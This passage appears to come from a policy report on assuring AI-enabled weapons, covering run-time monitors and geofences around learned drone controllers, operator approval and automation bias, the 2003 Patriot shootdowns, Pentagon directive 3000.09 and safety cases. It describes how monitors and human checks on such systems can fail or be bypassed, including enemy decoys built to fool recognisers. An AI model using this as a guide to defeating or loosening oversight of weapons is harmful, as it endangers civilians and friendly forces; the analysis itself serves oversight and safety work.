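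Suppose a drone had a detector that matched ODIN's best result, and that unfamiliar scenes cause a wrongful strike once in 10,000 attacks. If the detector catches all but 4.3% of those scenes, the rate falls to about one in 230,000, which is a large improvement but still short of one in a million. The detector would also reject 5% of familiar scenes, or about 500 attacks in 10,000. An army might accept that for attack drones, although the F-16 pilots' reaction to false alarms suggests that someone would soon want to make the detector less sensitive.

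The calculation probably overestimates the detector's performance on a drone. The images in these tests came from different collections, while a dangerous scene for a drone may differ only slightly from its training images. The detector would not flag a bus that looks exactly like an army truck, because the image is familiar even though the label is wrong. An enemy who builds decoys will also try to make them look familiar.

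### Limits that can still be enforced

A trusted monitor can still restrict the circumstances of an attack, even if it can't judge the target. Nagarajan and colleagues list area, duration, altitude and speed among the limits that run-time assurance can enforce, and similar limits can apply to a weapon:

- **Area.** The monitor blocks an attack outside a marked zone, or inside a protected one such as the surroundings of a hospital.
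- **Time.** Permission to attack expires at a set time, so a drone that has lost contact can't go on hunting after the situation has changed.
- **Target type.** The monitor blocks attacks on anything of the wrong size or speed, or without a distinctive signal such as a military radar's. Such rules exclude many mistakes, but a bus and an army truck may both pass.
- **Abort.** An operator's order overrides the learned controller. Where jamming may block the order, the drone can require a fresh permission before it attacks and break off if none arrives.

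The last of these depends on an operator who has the time and information to decide. The others work without one because they compare a few numbers with preset limits. Engineers can test such checks thoroughly and often prove them correct, as long as the learned controller cannot change the limits or bypass the checks.

The limits can conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe a design that handles the most urgent danger first, so an aircraft about to hit the ground may cross a forbidden boundary while pulling up. That is the right choice over a training range, but along a tense border the designer may prefer to let the drone crash.

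A small zone and a short time limit also reduce the number of people a misidentified target can endanger. If only soldiers are in the zone while the permission lasts, a recogniser that confuses buses with army trucks can't cause the drone to hit a civilian bus. This requires someone to know that the zone is free of civilians, which the drone's software can't establish.

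## Giving an operator control that works

No trusted program can yet determine whether the people in a vehicle are lawful targets, so armies usually leave that judgement to a person. An operator may know things the drone can't sense, such as that friendly troops captured some enemy trucks this morning. But that knowledge helps only if the operator can see what the drone is about to do, has time to think, can reach the drone and has the authority to refuse. (Whether law or morality demands such control, under the disputed standard of "meaningful human control", is a separate question.)

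### Three ways to involve a person

Under *approval*, a weapon can't attack until a person authorises that particular attack. Under *supervision*, it attacks unless a person stops it. Under *preset limits*, a person decides beforehand where, when and against what the weapon may attack, and then has no further role. Engineers often call approval "in the loop" control and supervision "on the loop" control. A weapon with preset limits is an autonomous weapon system, and a supervised weapon usually counts as autonomous too, because it can attack without human help.

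| What the person needs | Approval | Supervision | Preset limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | The target and its surroundings | Every attack in progress, and the mode the system is in | Who and what will be in the area for the whole period |
| Time | Enough to judge each target | Enough to notice an error and stop the attack | Enough to plan before launch |
| Radio link | Working when the drone requests a decision | Working until the point of no recall | Needed only until launch |
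| Authority | To refuse an attack | To stop an attack under way | To narrow the limits or cancel the mission |
| If the link fails | The drone can't attack | The attack goes ahead, unless designers chose otherwise | Nothing changes |

Supervision is more than a slight relaxation of approval, because it reverses the effect of inattention. If the operator is looking at another screen, a supervised drone fires, whereas one that needs approval would wait.

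### Ten seconds per decision

Suppose one operator approves attacks for twelve drones, and each drone requests a decision every two minutes. Working without breaks, the operator has ten seconds per decision to study the picture, check where friendly troops and civilians are, and answer.

Requests also won't arrive at even intervals. If they arrive at random and each takes eight seconds to judge, a request waits an average of 16 seconds before the operator looks at it, so an answer takes 24 seconds on average. The final stretch of a Lupynis attack takes about 18 seconds. If decisions take longer than ten seconds each, the operator falls further behind over time.

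Giving each operator three drones would allow 40 seconds per decision, but armies have reasons to give each operator more. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes an American corps that used the Maven Smart System, software that helps to identify targets. With twenty people, the corps matched a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. The paper also reports that American forces used Maven extensively in the war against Iran, where information reached commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Armies could use the time saved to check each target more carefully or to attack more targets.

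### How many errors an operator must catch

If the system errs once in 1,000 engagements and the operator catches 90% of the errors, one engagement in 10,000 still ends in a wrongful strike. If the operator catches half, one in 2,000 does. Over two million engagements, that means 200 or 1,000 wrongful strikes, compared with 2,000 if nobody checks. The operator is worth having, but both rates are far above one in a million. To reach that rate, the operator could miss only one error in 1,000.

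Testers can measure how often an operator catches errors by planting known errors among the requests. If the operator catches all 29 of 29 planted errors, testers can be 95% confident that the catch rate is above 90%. Showing a rate above 99.9% with the same confidence would take about 3,000 planted errors without a miss.

The calculation also assumes that people check equally well however rarely the software errs, which is doubtful. An operator who checks one decision every ten seconds encounters an error about every three hours if the system errs once in 1,000 engagements, but only about once in 35 eight-hour shifts if it errs once in 100,000. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people followed bad advice more often when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Cutting the software's error rate tenfold may therefore cut the combined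 error rate of drone and operator by less than tenfold.

Real errors may also be harder to catch than planted ones, because whatever misleads a recogniser, such as low sun, may fool an operator who sees the same picture. The operator's check is most useful when it draws on a separate source of information, such as a second drone's camera or a record of friendly movements.

Operators also make errors. If the system makes one error in 1,000 engagements, an operator who wrongly refuses 5% of correct requests will block about 50 justified attacks in the same period. A missile-defence crew with the same error rate would let one missile in twenty through.

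### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles. In its semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises it, and in its automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Engineers wrote its classification rules by hand, but its crews, like anyone supervising a trained recogniser, saw a label on a screen and had little means of checking it.

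On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot battery's display showed an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight at the battery. The battery's crew sent an electronic identification signal, which friendly aircraft are supposed to answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. Their missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

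The British inquiry found many contributing causes. The software's definition of an anti-radiation missile covered types from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have, and was broad enough to fit a Tornado descending to land. The aircraft's identification equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit instruments didn't show. The battery lacked the codes for a second identification method that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and knew little about other air traffic.

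The army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, with little practice in recognising false alarms. If this crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. The American investigation found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed procedures and rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The crew could decide whether to fire, but almost all the information they had was misleading.

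*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes a safeguard that commanders then added. Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked with Patriot since the 1970s. Batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone had taken a "second look". On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile. The officer in charge at battalion level ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare, and either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired, destroying a US Navy F/A-18 and killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

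Hawley attributes the false missile track to electromagnetic interference. According to the official summary, however, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two batteries and a command centre each mistook the aircraft for a missile, and the centre ordered the launch. Each matching report made the operators more confident. But similar radars running similar software can make the same mistake, so the agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed.

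An army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley considers this unfair hindsight, and US Central Command said it would take no disciplinary action.

A Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board (2005), found that Patriot had operated largely automatically and that operators had learned to trust its software. This suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq Patriot faced nine ballistic missiles among 41,000 coalition flights. The panel called for more operator involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training. It also judged the missile defence a substantial success, because Patriot engaged all nine missiles and none did any damage.

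Patriot shot down only about one friendly aircraft per 20,000 flights, yet by Hawley's count two of its 11 engagements were against friendly aircraft. When friendly aircraft vastly outnumber enemy missiles, even a rare labelling error can account for a large share of the alarms. A crew trained to expect missiles would have had little sense of how many alarms could be friendly aircraft. According to an army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), after 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles, some of the skills officers needed to keep track of the wider situation had "atrophied".

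Major General Michael Vane later asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley had warned in 1992 against relying on the automatic mode. In his view, the army had trusted the system naively and not prepared its crews to oversee it. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) uses the shootdowns as evidence that flaws in how armed forces buy and develop software contribute to accidents, a problem that better crews alone would not fix.

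Similar mistakes still happen. In December 2024 the USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18F over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another, but no one was killed, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025). But a misidentification alone doesn't show that anyone trusted a machine too much, because crews can make the same mistake without one.

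### Experiments on automation bias

*Automation bias* is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It can lead them to follow bad advice, or to do nothing because the machine raised no alarm. Experiments can isolate it better than accident reports, because researchers control whether the advice is right.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each person learned to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by the shape of the wings and tail, practised five times, and then judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds each. After most answers they received advice, supposedly from a human analyst or an AI system, and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and chose at random whether the advice was right.

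People changed their answers after 23% of the recommendations. When the advice came from AI, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Moderate familiarity with AI may therefore make people more willing to defer to it.

This measure counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so it shows reliance rather than bias. The participants also got an average of only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, which is hardly better than guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to defer to an adviser described as well tested.

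Kahn and colleagues ran the same test in May 2025 on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They looked at the easier trials, in which a careful person could verify the answer. When the AI's advice was wrong, cadets changed an estimated 8.3% of their answers to match it, while the public changed an estimated 18.2%. The gap remained after adjusting for practice scores and knowledge of AI.

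This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that military training caused the difference. The cadets were volunteers from a selective academy, and the public had taken the test three years earlier. The cadets also took the test at a computer, not under the conditions a Patriot crew faced.

These experiments could understate the bias of operators who see the machine's label first, as the Patriot crew did. Everyone in the experiments gave an answer before seeing the advice, and people who have committed to an answer may defend it.

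The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, while the description made almost no difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-calibrated trust. But the "well-tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other, because whether each gave the right answer was random. The cadets were responding to a claim about testing, and an operator who does the same can be misled if the claim is false.

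### When people reject correct advice

Too little trust in an automated system can also kill. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own wrong judgement instead. Ding counts this case, too, among those in which software development flaws played a part, so the crew's distrust of the system doesn't fully explain it.

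Kahn and colleagues also report that people rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, with almost no difference between cadets and the public. They conclude that people rejected good advice much more often than they followed bad advice.

The 45% figure is probably much too high. They describe counting only trials in which the advice contradicted the person's first answer. But 702 people with five easier trials each, and AI advice in four of nine conditions, would produce about 1,560 trials with AI advice in total, and the published count for the public is 1,592. The cadets' count fits the same pattern. Both counts therefore seem to include people who had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it. If so, the 45% is a poor measure of distrust. The rates for following wrong advice would also be too low, because they would include people whose first answer already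 matched the bad advice.

### Losing the operator when the attack is hardest

Jamming is strongest near the jammer, which defenders tend to place close to what they are protecting. A drone is therefore most likely to lose contact with its operator as it nears the target, just when the camera's view becomes clear enough for a person to notice a mistake. If the enemy is also jamming satellite navigation, the drone's estimate of its position may drift while nobody can correct it.

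A drone that carries on after losing its link is operating under preset limits, no longer under approval or supervision, and an assessor should judge it that way. Suppose the system errs once in 1,000 attacks, the operator catches 90% of errors when the link works, and in 30% of attacks jamming cuts the link before the operator can check. The remaining error rate is 0.001 × (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3), or about one in 2,700 attacks, nearly four times the rate with a perfect link.

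Speed has the same effect without any jamming. A missile travelling at 1,000 metres per second and first detected 60 kilometres away arrives in one minute. If twelve arrive together, one operator has five seconds for each. Hawley considers ballistic missile engagements too fast and complex for direct human participation, which is why Patriot needed an automatic mode. A person can then at most supervise the system, which may mean only watching it.

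Relying on the operator to step in at such moments is also risky because automation can leave people less prepared. UNIDIR cites aerospace research in which more autonomy sometimes increased users' workload and made it hard for them to understand what the system was doing. It concludes that pairing people with machines is not enough by itself to prevent accidents.

### Designing for an operator who is late, absent or wrong

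One response is to tighten the limits on area and time that a monitor enforces. A person can plausibly know who will be at one road junction for the next ten minutes, but not who will be in a whole district for the next six hours. The Defense Science Board similarly recommended safe corridors for aircraft returning past Patriot batteries. The British inquiry added that the Tornado might have taken a different route if planners had considered where the batteries were. These judgements, made after an accident, are sensible, but they don't show how many mistakes a corridor prevents.

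Designers also have to decide what a drone does when it loses contact with its operator. With *default abort*, it breaks off the attack. In the example above, this would cut the error rate to about one in 14,000 planned attacks, but drones would abandon 30% of them. Permissions that expire need to be short, since even one that lasts 30 seconds lets a drone flying at 100 km/h travel another 830 metres on outdated information.

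If a drone aborts by default when it loses its link, the enemy can stop every attack by jamming, which gives armies a strong reason to let drones continue. The Lupynis continues, which keeps the target a person chose but gives up the chance to change it. The Tornado inquiry found that a short delay would probably have corrected the label, which supports waiting when in doubt, but a missile-defence crew that waits may be hit.

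*Staged approval* has the operator confirm the target, arm the weapon and release it in separate steps. Hawley criticises Patriot's automatic mode for giving operators few points at which to influence an engagement. Keeping the launchers on standby added a stage, but Patriot still shot down the F/A-18 because an order to prepare was in effect an order to fire. Each stage needs its own command, and the display should show what that command will set off. A second confirmation adds little unless the operator can learn something new after the first.

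The display can reduce automation bias more directly. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs get people to verify the machine's output independently. For example, the software could hide its label until the operator has made a judgement. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. An operator with ten seconds per decision also doesn't have time for independent checking.

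Finally, operators can train on the system's known errors. The British inquiry criticised training that neglected false alarms, which supports this approach, and the West Point results are consistent with it, though neither isolates the effect of such training. A short introductory course could make operators rely too much on the system, since in the results from nine countries, people who knew a moderate amount relied most on AI advice. A better test would assign operators at random to practise on the recogniser's actual mistakes or to take the usual course, then compare how many planted errors each group catches. The army would have to update the training whenever developers retrain the network.

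## Deciding whether a system may be fielded

Training limits, tests, proofs, monitors and operators can each lower the risk of a wrongful strike, but some risk always remains, and someone has to decide whether to accept it. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) sets the procedure for American autonomous weapons. The Pentagon first issued this directive in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. It is department policy, not law, so the Pentagon can rewrite it or waive parts of it.

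### Who has to approve an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon needs senior approval twice. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must agree to it, along with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the place of the research one. Four groups of weapons are exempt from this review and go through ordinary procurement:

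- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected
- weapons that defend a staffed base, ship or vehicle against very fast or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they target equipment, not people
- supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles, again by targeting equipment
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

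A Patriot battery in automatic mode would probably fall into the second group, so the kind of system that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 could reach the field without this review.

A drone with a reinforcement-learned flight controller falls into the first group if an operator picks each target. It must still pass the directive's tests, but no senior official has to consider whether the learned controller flies it safely.

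The difference between a semi-autonomous weapon and an autonomous one can be small. A homing missile that finds its target after launch counts as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it likely that only the chosen targets will be in its view. Choosing a particular formation of tanks counts as choosing a target, but choosing any tank of a given model doesn't. According to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, the US Air Force describes its first two YFQ-44A uncrewed combat jets as semi-autonomous. That description is accurate only while people use the jets semi-autonomously.

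The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver clause does not mention the directive's separate requirements for testing and legal review, so those appear to stay in force.

### What the officials must verify

Before fielding, the three officials must verify that the realistic testing required by the directive has met a standard that fits the consequences of a mistaken attack. They also check the safety engineering, the operators' training, the legal review and the plan for monitoring the weapon in use.

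The tests must also show that developers can reprogram the system quickly if it misbehaves. This requirement is sensible, but every quick correction to a learned controller creates a version that the earlier tests didn't cover. The retesting required after each change includes a search for new "operating states". That term suits software with a list of modes, such as "search" and "attack", but retraining can change which vehicle the drone attacks without changing its modes.

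The directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", without setting a failure rate. It adds that this doesn't mean never engaging targets. It also has the research under secretary oversee work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, so numerical limits were evidently thought necessary but left for later.

The directive is best known for requiring that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It doesn't define "appropriate", but other clauses make the phrase somewhat more specific. The display must show the system's status and make clear what the operator has to do and what the system will do. Operators must also have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The weapon must complete an attack within the time and area its commander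 intended. If it can't, it must break off or get the operator's input.

None of these clauses requires a person to approve each target, and none sets a minimum time for a decision. A commander who fixes the zone, the period and the type of target before launch could meet the requirement, and so could an operator who has ten seconds to decide on each attack.

Outsiders can't tell how strictly officials apply any of this. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon.

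### An update that is overdue

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The deadline was 3 September. RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»*, a Russian-language summary of a Washington Post report, says that no new edition had appeared by the end of September. No public report of one had followed by early December, so the 2023 text appears to be still in force and nobody outside the government can say what will change. (A law of December 2023 requires the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any change, so they may hear first.)

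The memorandum could support a looser directive or a stricter one. It calls for removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, but it also requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action.

*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, observes that the directive has a fixed revision cycle for the first time. Annual revision makes sense for a technology that changes this quickly, but a weapon that takes three years to develop could start under one set of rules and come up for fielding under another.

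Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) questioned the 90-day deadline in a letter to the Pentagon and asked how the new text would prevent autonomous weapons from killing American troops. He also warned that an adversary might deliberately trigger an accident with a hastily fielded system, because the host country could respond by restricting American bases or overflights. An enemy who found a weakness in a recogniser would then have a reason to exploit it even if the military damage were small.

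Analysts disagree about the definitions too. The directive's definition of an autonomous weapon currently excludes software that only recommends targets. CSIS argues for treating the whole "kill chain", from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the existing definitions.

### Legal review of a weapon that learns

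Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty with more than 170 parties, requires a separate legal check. Under Article 36, a state that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the treaty, but the directive requires a preliminary legal review before formal development and a completed one before fielding. The treaty doesn't prescribe a method or require states to publish their findings, and only a minority of its parties are known to have a regular review procedure.

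Reviewers usually ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether its users can direct it at a military target and limit its effects. The last question is easy to answer for a rifle because the soldier decides whom to shoot. If software selects the target, the reviewer has to use test data to judge whether people using the weapon as intended could still distinguish soldiers from civilians and avoid excessive civilian harm.

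The law sets no tolerable error rate either, so lawyers can't look up whether a recogniser that mislabels one civilian vehicle in 1,000 makes a weapon indiscriminate. In practice, a reviewer can approve a weapon for narrow conditions, such as use against radar transmitters in an empty desert, and refuse to approve it for use in a town.

Retraining raises the question of whether a weapon's legal review still applies. If developers retrain a recogniser every week and a review takes ten days, each version is out of date before its review is finished. Exempting small changes doesn't solve this, because a small adjustment to a network's weights can change its output in an important scene.

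A more workable approach is to approve a range of changes in advance, together with tests that every new version must pass. The US medical regulator, the FDA, already accepts such plans for some devices that contain trained networks. The tests catch only the kinds of errors that somebody thought to test for, so a larger change would still need a new review. If a weapon kept learning during operations, reviewers would have no stable version to examine.

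Britain, which is a party to the treaty, has added general rules for military AI in JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It turns five principles (human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, reliability, and the mitigation of bias and harm) into duties for project teams. Parts of the ministry must appoint senior officers responsible for AI, and teams must assess ethical risks throughout a system's life. Unlike the American directive, JSP 936 also applies to AI that isn't part of a weapon. But it is a management framework, so teams still need another basis for deciding how many wrongful strikes to tolerate.

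### What civil aviation allows

Civil aviation has numerical limits, but its regulators have moved cautiously on learned software. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued guidance for machine learning in 2024 and proposed its first detailed rules in November 2025. EASA is starting with two levels of application. At level 1, the software assists a person, for example by pointing out a runway. At level 2, it works in a team with a person and may make some decisions under that person's oversight.

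EASA calls its central method *learning assurance*. Ordinary aviation software standards require developers to trace each line of code back to a written requirement, but an inspector can learn little about a trained network this way. Under learning assurance, developers define the conditions in which the network will operate and show that the training data cover them. They then test the network on separate data and check that the version installed in the aircraft behaves like the one they trained. They must also freeze the network before approval, so it can't learn in flight.

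The aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have been preparing a joint standard for the same purpose, known as ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. Its first edition concentrates on supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with known answers, and on networks that stay fixed after training.

This approach fits the prototype ACAS Xu networks well, because developers trained them to copy a table and an inspector can compare each output with that table. It doesn't yet fit a racing drone's controller. EASA's 2024 guidance left reinforcement learning for later, along with more independent systems that no person closely oversees. In reinforcement learning, the policy creates its own training data by flying, so an inspector can't check a fixed set of examples beforehand. The inspector would instead have to judge the quality of the simulator and the reward,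 and the rules would need to specify how.

A manufacturer can avoid some of this through run-time assurance, as in the ASTM standard for uncrewed aircraft, but that standard covers only flight. Neither EASA nor the standards bodies deal with choosing whom to attack, and European civil aviation rules don't apply to military aircraft.

### Joining the evidence in a safety case

An official may receive a proof about the flight controller, results from 30,000 simulated attacks and a study of operators, with no explanation of how they fit together. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It shows how the evidence fits together by dividing one top claim into smaller claims until evidence can support each of them directly. British defence contractors have had to write safety cases for years.

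The best-known method for a learned component is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published in 2021. It has six stages, each of which produces evidence and a piece of the argument. Applied to a recogniser that must tell buses from army trucks, they would run as follows:

1. **Scope.** Engineers work out which of the drone's hazards the recogniser could cause and what it must do to prevent them.
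2. **Requirements.** They turn this into measurable demands, such as labelling at most one civilian vehicle in 1,000 as military, at stated distances and in stated light.
3. **Data.** They show that the images for training and testing are accurate and cover those conditions, including buses in low sun.
4. **Learning.** They train the network and explain why they chose this version over others.
5. **Verification.** People outside the training team test it on images its developers have not used, and may add formal proofs.
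6. **Deployment.** Engineers check that it still meets the requirements on the real drone, with its actual camera and computer, and plan how to detect conditions outside the stated ones.

If a stage fails, the engineers return to an earlier one. Hawkins's team wrote AMLAS mainly for supervised learning, and York researchers later proposed a version for reinforcement learning. AMLAS covers only the learned component, so the claims about the zone, the operator and the radio link need a separate argument.

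A well-organised safety case can still be wrong. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. A public inquiry by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the dangers that led to the fire. The people involved had largely assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and treated the safety case as a formality. An official should therefore have someone independent try to refute the argument in a safety case before relying on it.

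### A safety case for a geofenced drone

Suppose an army wants to field an attack drone that may strike only in daylight, inside a marked zone, and for at most thirty minutes. An operator approves each target, and the drone breaks off the attack if it loses the radio link. The top claim could be that, under these conditions, fewer than one attack in a million ends in a wrongful strike.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | What could defeat it |
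|---|---|---|
| The drone never attacks outside the zone | Proof of the monitor's code; measured position errors, including under jamming | A falsified position |
| No civilians or friendly troops are in the zone | Surveillance; a record of how often earlier zones judged clear really were | People sheltering indoors or arriving after the last check |
| The recogniser rarely labels a civilian vehicle as military | The AMLAS argument; a deliberate search for failures | Decoys or unfamiliar light |
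| The operator catches most remaining errors | Trials with planted errors | A picture that misleads the operator too |
| The drone doesn't fall on anyone | Flight tests; a verified backup controller | A sensor fault that affects the backup as well |
| Every drone runs the version that testers examined | Signed software records | Retraining at the front that nobody recorded |

This example shows how much the sub-claims depend on one another. Suppose that one in 100 zones the army judges clear contains a civilian vehicle. Suppose also that, in those zones, the recogniser causes a wrongful request in one attack in 1,000, and the operator fails to reject one in ten of these requests. The rate of wrongful strikes is then 0.01 × 0.001 × 0.1, or one in a million. That uses up the whole limit, with no allowance for a falsified position or a drone that falls on a house.

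The multiplication also assumes that the safeguards fail independently. The haze that hid the vehicle from surveillance may also confuse the recogniser and the operator. If the recogniser errs in one of every 50 attacks in zones wrongly judged clear, and the operator misses half of those errors, the rate is 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.5, or one in 10,000.

The weakest claim is probably that the zone is clear of civilians. Engineers can test the monitor and the recogniser before the war, but people must judge each zone afresh, and they may be in a hurry. This claim also does the most to limit harm from the recogniser's unknown faults. An army could measure how often it is wrong fairly cheaply, by continuing to watch zones after declaring them clear, without attacking anything. Finding no civilians in about 300 such zones would support an error rate below one in 100, provided the watchers could have seen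 anyone who was there.

### What reopens the decision

The directive requires a new senior review when a weapon's algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so substantially that they fall outside the earlier approval. It doesn't explain how to measure "substantially". In the geofenced example, moving from farmland to a city should clearly count, since it undermines both the claim about civilians and the recogniser's test results. Retraining on 200 new photographs is harder to judge, but engineers can use the safety case to trace which claims relied on the old network. The proof of the monitor still holds after retraining, while the recogniser's earlier test results no longer apply.

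Some aircraft are designed to have their software changed often. The YFQ-44A has switched between two companies' autonomy software during a flight, Hindustan Times reports, and its operators can load new tactics as software updates. Approval of such an aircraft would mean little unless it specified which software versions it covered.

Someone has to monitor a system after deployment to notice changes that could justify reopening the decision to field it. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a review by Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), of ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials on three of the ten didn't know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously after deployment. The office that helps projects follow the Pentagon's AI guidelines had filled three of its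 ten authorised posts as of February. Ten projects are a small sample, some were at an early stage, and not all were weapons. For an autonomous weapon, though, the directive makes monitoring a condition of fielding, so not knowing whether anyone will monitor it would be a reason to refuse to field it.

An incident should reopen the fielding decision for every system that runs the same software, because they may all share the fault. After the Tornado shootdown, commanders kept Patriot in service with one added safeguard, and it shot down another friendly aircraft eleven days later. Investigators also need records that survive the weapon's explosion. Ukrainian specialists learned what the drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia had been trained to strike, but only because the onboard computer was unencrypted.

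### Pressure to field faster

The Pentagon has reduced the staff who check operational tests. Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to judge weapons independently of the programmes that build them. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons makes the office responsible for overseeing test standards, evaluating the weapons under its oversight and setting rules for collecting data after fielding. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 to 46 and end its contractor support. He said the office performed redundant work and that the cut would save more than $300 million a year. The armed services still run their own tests, but they are less independent because they want the weapons they are testing.

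Deadlines add to the pressure. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the new command is due to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027, with a commander nominated by 7 January. The planning effort is called Project Agincourt. Congress may have to grant some of the command's intended powers, but the memo notes that the secretary can delegate existing ones if legislation doesn't come. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026), the office running the project can already influence testing priorities. The people responsible for speed will therefore help to decide what gets tested. (The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, also anticipates more autonomy.)

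Advocates of faster fielding argue that delay also harms people, because a base without a defence against drones stays exposed until officials approve one. According to The Straits Times, Hegseth said that war was changing faster than the process that supports it. The White House memorandum adds that AI can make attacks more precise and spare civilians, and that competitors use such systems with little regard for human oversight. If a new recogniser makes fewer mistakes than the one in service, each month of review leads to deaths that the new one would have prevented.

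A Pentagon memo on weapons that shoot down drones is one example of faster approval. According to the announcement reproduced in the St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, legal reviews should generally take no more than ten days once reviewers have the information they need. The services won't repeat a safety review of the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Officials who refuse a request must give written reasons, and if they don't act within 30 days, the requester notifies the secretary's office. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that a corrected version followed in November.

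Reusing a valid review saves time without lowering the standard, as long as "same configuration" includes the same trained network. The rule on refusals is more worrying, because requiring a doubtful official to justify a refusal makes approval the easier choice, even when the evidence is insufficient.

The leaders of Project Agincourt, Owen West and Max Strasiser, argue that paper reviews are poor evidence. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes their letter of 19 October, in which they promise that the Pentagon will use competitions, exercises and combat to decide which systems to expand and which to drop. They did not specify when operational testing would begin. They are right that combat exposes weaknesses no test range reproduces, and 50 attacks are enough to tell a drone that usually hits from one that usually misses. But ruling out a wrongful-strike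 rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 attacks without a wrongful strike, and someone has to establish who was hit in each, while people near the targets bear the risk that the drone is less safe than hoped.

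## Whether human control should be required by law

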